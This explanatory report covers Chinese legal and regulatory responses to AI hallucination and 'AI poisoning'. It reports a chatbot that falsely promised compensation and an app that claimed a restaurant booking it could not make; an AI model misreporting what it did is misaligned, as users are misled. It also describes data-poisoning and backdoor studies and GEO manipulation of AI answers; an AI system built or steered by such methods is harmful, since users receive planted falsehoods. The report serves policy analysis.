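A court has considered whether an AI service is responsible for false output, in what the Chinese press calls the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. A man surnamed Liang, who had a relative taking the university entrance examination, asked an AI service about a university and got wrong information about its campus. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan if its content was wrong, and suggested that he sue. Liang then sued the developer.

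The Hangzhou Internet Court found the company not at fault and dismissed the claim, in a ruling that was in the news by late January 2026. Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The law forbids toxic, harmful or illegal output, and providers must strictly review for it. The law sets no explicit duty to review for ordinary inaccuracies, and the court found that checking the accuracy of everything a model generates was beyond current technology. The company had also warned users that the service could be wrong.

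The promise of money did not help Liang. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told the newspaper that an AI system is not a person in civil law and cannot bear civil liability. Liang had to show that the company itself had done something wrong.

Chinese law treats a chatbot as a service, as Tao Qian of the China University of Political Science and Law explains in Legal Daily's *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026). If it were a product, the company could be strictly liable for harm from a defect, however careful it had been. With a service, the court considers whether the provider took reasonable care. A model will still produce some false answers even if its provider takes every reasonable precaution, so liability for fault cannot guarantee accuracy. This standard is close to the tolerance Zhou Hongyi asked for in 2025.

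Operators can still be liable for their AI's answers. A man surnamed Li searched for his own name on a mobile search service. The AI answer included a claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, with his photograph in work clothes beside the text. Li complained by email without success. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ordered the operator to apologise in writing. It reasoned that the company had actively combined and published the information, and so owed a higher duty of care than a site that only hosts other people's posts.

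The rulings probably differ partly because the harms differ. A false criminal record damages a named person's reputation, which the civil code protects, whereas a wrong campus is an ordinary mistake that an applicant can check. Users also have duties. A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for publishing an AI-written article that falsely presented an unrelated firm as a subsidiary of a well-known company. The blogger knew the text might be wrong but neither checked nor clearly labelled it.

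Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who had commented on labels in 2025, supports a safe harbour for experimental technology but thinks a company that encourages unreasonable trust should not be able to use hallucination as an excuse. In a May 2026 example from Legal Daily, an AI app told a customer in Zhenjiang that it had reserved a table, although it had no way of contacting the restaurant. When a reporter later made the same request, the app replied that it could not make bookings. The company could easily have prevented this error because it knew what its own app could do. Courts are working out the limits case by case, and Xu (2026), in *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, argues that neither China nor the European Union has yet developed a legal response aimed specifically at hallucination.

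### Does cleaner training data help?

Authoritative data can enter an AI system when a developer trains the model or when the system looks something up to answer a question. Better training data would not have stopped Apollo-9, because the models found the articles by searching the live web.

There are still good reasons to clean training data. A study by Tsinghua University, Ant Group and Nanyang Technological University found that models trained on Chinese web text were heavily contaminated with adult, gambling and spam material, according to a machine-written OECD summary, *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (2025). In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security called polluted data a fundamental challenge to AI safety, according to Zou's *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (2025).

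Chinese coverage of that warning popularised the claim that harmful output rises by 11.2 per cent if just 0.01 per cent of training text is false. Science and Technology Daily (2025) printed this figure, along with a 7.2 per cent rise for 0.001 per cent false text, and credited only "research". A speaker at the Guangming Daily forum repeated the 11.2 per cent figure in October 2026, again without naming a study.

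The numbers appear to come from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team had an older OpenAI model write fake medical articles, mixed them into a standard training dataset and trained new models on it. They gave each model the beginnings of sentences about medical topics and had people review hundreds of the completions for harmful advice. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on common benchmarks, so a developer might not have noticed the damage.

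The experiment supports a narrower claim than the popular one. The models had 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small compared with the chatbots people use. "Harmful" meant medically harmful, and in the vaccine tests both the false text and the questions were about vaccines. The same quantity of random errors, spread over unrelated subjects, would not necessarily have the same effect. The figure also varied between experiments. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 0.001 per cent of vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8 per cent in a run on 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models learn from.

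The 11.2 per cent figure is not a general law, but the danger is real. The fake articles for that larger run cost five US dollars. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports a later, bigger study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which suggests that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. The study looked at backdoors, secret phrases that trigger bad behaviour, and did not measure everyday factual errors.

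Clean data would not end hallucination either. Models were far from reliable in September 2025, according to *大語言模型幻覺控制能力測評報告* (HKU Business School, 2025). The school asked 37 Chinese and American models questions in Chinese and scored them on factual accuracy and on faithfulness to the user's instructions and material. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored highest overall, with 86. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was the best Chinese model at 73, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 60. Several models got full marks for faithfulness, but none scored above 73 for factual accuracy.

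The test included models from the companies of two executives who spoke about hallucination at the 2025 Two Sessions. The model from Zhou's 360 scored 55. Spark 4.0 Ultra from iFlytek, whose chairman Liu Qingfeng had warned about DeepSeek's hallucinations, came last with 41.

The school concluded that reasoning models did relatively well. The thinking versions of Claude 4 Opus and Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored higher than the non-thinking versions, but DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3, and Grok 3 scored lower when it reasoned. Developers have since updated or replaced the tested models, and the scores are not error rates. The test also did not separate the effect of training data from other differences between the models.

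### Looking things up in trusted places

Retrieval from trusted sources is more promising for questions that have an official answer. A system that checked the university's website would probably have given Liang the right campus. Zhou and Liu Qingfeng recommended connecting models to specialist knowledge bases, and Tao lists the same technique among the measures platforms should take.

Alber and colleagues tested a related idea, checking a model's answers after it had written them. Their software broke each answer into simple statements, such as a drug, the word "treats" and a disease, and looked for a match among 416,302 relationships in a medical database. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. The team also tried a vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it contained only about 11 per cent of the true, harmless relationships, according to their supplementary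 methods. The vocabulary mainly links synonyms, so it was the wrong reference for this job even though it was a respected official source.

Shopping advice is much less clear-cut than medicine. Cheng reported that Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China proposed a "white list" of trusted sources after the Apollo-9 broadcast. Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University, wanted developers to prioritize credible data and reduce or remove material of doubtful origin, according to China Daily's *AI data 'poisoning' requires greater attention* (2026).

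Luo and Chen tested a mild version of this by moving more credible sites up the search results. It helped every model but removed only about a sixth of the fake recommendations. Filters that required agreement between sources, or with the model's existing knowledge, worked better against fakes but also suppressed 52 to 79 per cent of legitimate recommendations. Instructions to be sceptical made the commercial closed models more susceptible to fakes on average. A strict whitelist would have blocked the insider's articles, but it would also exclude genuine customer reviews of small new restaurants.

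### Who decides what counts as authoritative?

China Media Project raises a political objection to the campaign against "AI poisoning". It accepts that consumers face real harm, but argues that the Party has long used the language of contamination to justify control over information. Four days before the broadcast, Miao Wei, a senior CPPCC member, wrote in People's Daily about "model poisoning" alongside "value infiltration", a phrase associated with warnings about hostile Western forces. The Guangming Daily forum also mixed the two subjects. Meng's list of AI pollution included invented news and fraud, as well as foreign models' "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

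*Controlling information in the age of AI* shows how filtering can make a model's answers less accurate. When testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as the model began to write "Liu". Liu Xiaobo, a dissident, won the Peace Prize in 2010, so the filter had removed a correct answer. If officials choose the authoritative sources, a model's answers can match all of them and still leave the user misinformed.

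Those who want trusted sources can fairly reply that every search system has to rank pages somehow. Declining to rank by reliability leaves the decision to whoever publishes the most, which is how Apollo-9 reached the top. The blogger aritang reports that AI models now correctly describe the wristband as a fake, because news coverage of the broadcast has displaced the planted articles. But the models still could not detect the trick, which worked again the next day when a creator on the video site Bilibili repeated it with another invented product.

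The reply justifies ranking sources, but not giving the state the final word on every subject. A university is the natural authority on where its campus is, and a product register could show whether a wristband exists. Both can be right without political approval, and users can check them. An official list of sources is much harder to defend for history or current politics, where the body that approves the sources may also be the subject of the question.

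## How did officials and commentators respond?

On 14 March 2025, four days after the CPPCC session closed, China's internet regulator and three other agencies published rules on labelling AI-generated content. The rules overlap with much of what members had asked for, including traceable files and checks by platforms. But officials had been preparing them for well over a year, and the regulator did not mention the CPPCC when it explained them.

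### Replies and remarks

There is no known public reply to any of the 2025 proposals on false AI content. If the proposals committee filed them, written answers should exist, but the published record consists of totals, which don't show what happened to proposals on AI. CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026) reports that State Council departments handled 4,868 CPPCC proposals in 2025, adopted more than 4,900 recommendations from members and deputies combined, and introduced over 2,200 policy measures. Prosecutors finished their 289 replies on 18 July 2025, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPP highlights progress in handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2025).

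In 2026, Shanghai's market regulator published a reply, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0984号代表建议的答复*, to Yu Qiujing, a deputy in the city's legislature who wanted stronger action on false advertising. The agency described an AI tool that analyses advertisements in livestreams and online shops. It also promised to be careful about waiving penalties for first-time offenders, and marked the suggestion as adopted. No comparable reply to Gan Huatian or Hainizat Tohuti is public.

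During the 2025 session, officials spoke about AI safety only in general terms. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Chen Changsheng, who helped lead the drafting of the government's work report, told a press conference that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety". The work report did not address AI safety. The state planning commission referred to "integrating safety and ethics" into AI research and applications, which it had not done explicitly before. None of these statements was a response to a particular CPPCC member.

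### What the labelling measures require

The measures cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require two kinds of label. The full text is in the regulator's notice, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025).

Visible labels must be easy for users to notice. A chatbot can show a notice beside its text, and an audio service can add a spoken warning or a distinctive rhythm. A video needs a label on its opening frame and another near the player. The labeling duty applies to services whose output could confuse or mislead the public. The label must also stay in any downloaded file.

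A hidden label in the file's metadata records that the content is AI-generated, along with a reference number and the name or code of the service that made it. The regulator encourages digital watermarks but does not require them, and it does not require hidden labels inside text. It said these techniques were still difficult or could raise companies' costs.

Platforms where people post content must check the metadata. Their warning to viewers depends on what they find:

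| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. An investigator could then trace a file from the service that generated it to the site that spread it. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and, if so, check its labelling documents. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label.

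A sizeable exception lets a service supply content without a visible label once the user has asked for it and accepted responsibility for labelling. The service must then keep a log for at least six months. The hidden label is still required.

Gan wanted source tracing, and the metadata provides a simple form of it without a blockchain. Tohuti wanted accountable platforms, which must now carry out specific checks. Members who wanted heavier punishment got less of what they wanted, because the measures contain no penalties of their own and leave offences to existing laws. The measures, which the regulator described as a "normative document" that spells out earlier rules, also rank below the State Council regulations that Lü Hongbing had proposed. A chatbot that hallucinates still complies with the measures if it correctly labels its answer as AI-generated.

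Some platforms were already doing part of this work. Jin (2025), in *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content*, described a film review that carried the label "Suspected AI-Generated Content" on a knowledge-sharing site, which also recommended the review to far fewer people.

### Could the 2025 proposals have caused the rule?

The CPPCC proposals could not have prompted the labelling rules, because the draft rules were public almost six months before the session. The dates below come mainly from Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024), China Daily (2025), the national standard GB 45438-2025 and Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (2025).

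| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 August 2023 | A standards committee publishes a draft guide to labelling generative AI content |
| 14 September 2024 | The regulator publishes the draft measures for comment |
| 14 October 2024 | The comment period ends |
| 21 February 2025 | The regulator announces a campaign against AI misuse that includes enforcing labels |
| 28 February 2025 | The authorities issue the mandatory technical standard |
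| 4 March 2025 | The CPPCC session opens |
| 7 March 2025 | The four agencies date the final measures |
| 14 March 2025 | The agencies publish them |
| 25 March 2025 | The CPPCC holds its meeting on handling the year's proposals |
| 1 September 2025 | The measures and the standard take effect |

The agencies published the final text 11 days before the CPPCC met to discuss the handling of the proposals. The 2023 guide had already specified that a text label should take up at least 0.3 per cent of the screen or be at least 20 pixels high.

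Li Dongsheng, the NPC deputy who runs TCL, had suggested giving companies time to prepare before penalties began. The measures allowed about six months, but officials had apparently settled on that delay before the session opened, since the standard issued on 28 February already set a start date of 1 September.

Members may still have had some influence in other ways. They could have commented on the 2024 draft, and proposals from earlier years could have encouraged the regulator to write it. In its explanation, the regulator referred to concern "from all sectors of society" and to research, consultation and technical trials, without naming anyone. The 2025 proposals probably helped to publicise and justify a policy that was already nearly complete.

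### Campaigns and police cases

The regulator's main tool after the session was "Qinglang" (clear and bright), its annual campaign against online misconduct. The first phase of the 2025 drive against AI misuse dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and 960,000 pieces of illegal content, according to Li Shaobo, a business scholar at the Southern University of Science and Technology, in Guangming Daily. Platforms in Zhejiang province blocked or removed 25.5 million items. That total includes questions users typed as well as published material, so it is not a count of falsehoods. In early 2026 the broadcasting regulator began its own campaign against AI "magic edits", which Zhang Kaili had raised as a problem a year before.

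Enforcement was often slow. Three months after the measures took effect, People's Daily Online (2025) reported that the head of content safety at a news platform had admitted that AI-generated images and videos could go unflagged for hours. One account had used AI to produce 4,000 to 7,000 fake news items a day and had earned more than 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 US dollars) daily. An AI-generated video showed a well-known athlete selling eggs, and a product link associated with it recorded more than 47,000 sales.

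In the first half of 2026, police investigated more than 170 cases of people using AI tools to create online rumours, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Without a figure for an earlier period, this number does not show whether such rumours are becoming more common. It also does not measure the number of posts, since one case may involve thousands.

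On 18 August the police publicised 14 rumour cases, several of which involved AI. A man in Henan made a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A man in Jiangsu falsely claimed that a company's driving video was AI-generated. Labels on fakes do little against that kind of false claim, because an unlabelled video could be real or a fake that has lost its label. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced possible criminal charges.

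### GEO for governments

Most of the documented steps on generative engine optimisation (GEO), the technique behind the Apollo-9 wristband, came from industry. The China Advertising Association and the social platform Xiaohongshu began work on standards and enforcement, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China*, a machine-written summary with few details. Market regulators can treat deceptive GEO as false advertising, and Shanghai's monitoring tool might catch some of it, but they have no national rule on record specifically for GEO.

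Some officials are adopting the technique. On 12 October 2026, Hunan Daily, the provincial Party newspaper, launched a "trusted GEO" service with 360, the company founded by Zhou Hongyi. The service supplies AI models with material from official sources, and Changsha's culture and tourism bureau was the first to sign up. Liu Baiting (2026) argued that officials everywhere should do the same in *群众遇事问AI，干部先要懂AI*, a commentary published on a Hunan news site. In one of Liu's examples, a tourism bureau had abolished a ticket discount and updated its website, but AI systems kept telling people about the old offer. Liu wrote that officials often publish scanned documents or outdated figures that models can't use, and that they should regularly check what AI says about their area, correct mistakes, and publish information in a machine-readable form.

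This is the closest thing to a working supply of authoritative data for public AI services, and it makes sense for ticket prices, which a tourism bureau knows better than anyone. But Liu also wanted officials to look after their area's image in AI answers, and a tourism bureau is not a neutral judge of whether its own scenery is worth the trip.

### Deepfakes are in the plan, but the law is still being studied

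The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, came out at the March 2026 Two Sessions. It calls for stronger security assessments, better laws and ethical guidelines, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. Its only specific examples of risk are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out. These don't include hallucination, so ministries that follow the plan closely will have a clearer reason to pursue fraudsters than to make chatbots more accurate.

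Work on a general AI law moved slowly. In March 2025 the NPC Standing Committee, which runs the legislature between sessions, promised only to "strengthen legislative research". A year later it used essentially the same language, although it now gave AI its own sentence. The justice minister, He Rong, pledged to "accelerate research and legislation", but Concordia AI did not think a comprehensive law was imminent. It expected lawmakers to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they had recently done with the Cybersecurity Law.

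Xinhua reported that by August 2026 the legislature had put AI-related legislation on its preliminary agenda, without giving a date for a bill. The Supreme People's Court was also preparing judicial policies on AI and data rights. These policies might settle some liability questions sooner than a new law could.

### Heavier penalties or lighter duties?

In People's Daily in August 2025, Yang Qingwang, vice-dean of the law school at Central South University, called for tougher enforcement. He argued that people who spread AI rumours still face too few consequences and that investigators struggle to collect evidence. He wanted courts to have clear rules for evidence involving AI, and platforms to disclose how their algorithms work where this would not expose trade secrets or personal data. Xu Xiaoke of Beijing Normal University proposed using visible and hidden labels to trace rumours back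 to the people responsible, and judicial interpretations to define each party's duties.

The account that earned 10,000 yuan a day supports Yang's point about cost, since a small fine would take away little of that income. But evidence may matter more, because a severe penalty deters few people if police can rarely prove who made a video.

Tao Qian, the law professor who explained why Chinese law treats a chatbot as a service, warned in Legal Daily that excessive regulation could burden companies with compliance work and hold back innovation. She still wanted national standards setting out separate duties for model developers and the companies that offer models to the public, and an easy way for users to report errors. Zhang Linghan, who supports safe harbours for experimental technology, would nevertheless require companies to disclose the data sources and logic of algorithms that affect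 the public interest. Their positions are closer to Yang's than they appear, because Tao and Zhang object mainly to punishing developers for errors that reasonable care would not have prevented, while Yang was talking about people who spread rumours and platforms that leave them up.

Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang (2026), in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值*, supported part of Zhou's argument. They argued that hallucination cannot be eliminated by technical means, that it could be useful, and that the acceptable rate should vary with the task. They suggested adjusting a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how readily it chooses less likely words. A novelist might want a high setting, for example, and a pharmacist a low one. This is more precise than Zhou's general call for tolerance, but a low temperature only makes answers more predictable, so a model whose most likely answer is wrong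 will give that answer more consistently.

Miao Wei, the senior CPPCC member who had written about "model poisoning", favoured a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision before the full rules apply. He also proposed an emergency system for AI security, with regular drills.

The Guangming Daily forum on "AI pollution", published on 15 October 2026, leaned towards more control. Meng Lu, who defined such pollution broadly enough to include hallucinations and copyright infringement, argued that penalties did not yet match the profits from illegal content. Meng also argued that it could easily be unclear whether the developer, the person who wrote the prompt, the account holder or the platform was responsible. Meng proposed giving each of them a separate duty and linking labels, generation logs and platform records into a chain of evidence. Regulators would also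 audit training data in important fields.

Peng Chenming of the University of International Business and Economics focused more on financial incentives. Checking facts and conducting interviews is expensive, while AI can fill search results with reports and comments on a breaking story almost for free. This gives careful publishers less reason to continue. Labels do not change those incentives unless platforms also stop rewarding volume, and a penalty for false content would not affect the many dull but accurate articles.

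Li Shaobo thought China had begun to control the worst problems in the main sectors, but pollution was still spreading overall as the tools became cheaper. He wanted platforms and app stores to do the first screening, with stricter human review for medicine, finance, public safety and children. Tao might well accept that, since it would concentrate the burden where mistakes do the most damage. Meng's data audits would be harder to reconcile with Tao's position because they would add work for developers before anything had gone wrong.

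### Invented evidence in reports to officials

False AI content had also reached the political advice system. The Henan committee of the China Democratic League said in a notice on 15 August 2026 that it had found AI-invented cases and data in its public opinion reports. The notice covered reports that local branches had sent in July, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site.

Public opinion reports are short, quick accounts of social problems or public concerns, and are a separate channel from CPPCC proposals. CPPCC members, NPC deputies and the smaller parties all use them. The Henan committee criticised branches for converting local CPPCC proposals directly into such reports.

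The committee accepted 97 of the 261 reports it received in July, or 37.2 per cent. Besides AI-written reports, the notice complained of badly chosen topics, vague analysis, missing evidence and several near-identical reports from the same unit. The committee did not count the AI-written reports, so it is unclear how many of the other 164 were rejected because of AI use.

In a Beijing Youth Daily commentary two days later, Wang Changlian blamed the pressure to submit reports regularly. Staff with a target to meet can type a few keywords instead of visiting residents, and higher-level officials may then base decisions on problems that do not exist. This explanation is plausible, though Wang offered no evidence about how the Henan reports were written. He recommended judging branches by the quality of their reports and using software to detect AI text.

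The Henan committee now requires branches to verify every case and figure and to take any news material from official media. It prefers that they use their own field research or authoritative industry data. Each report must end with the author's job and position in the League, so that the committee can trace the information to a person.
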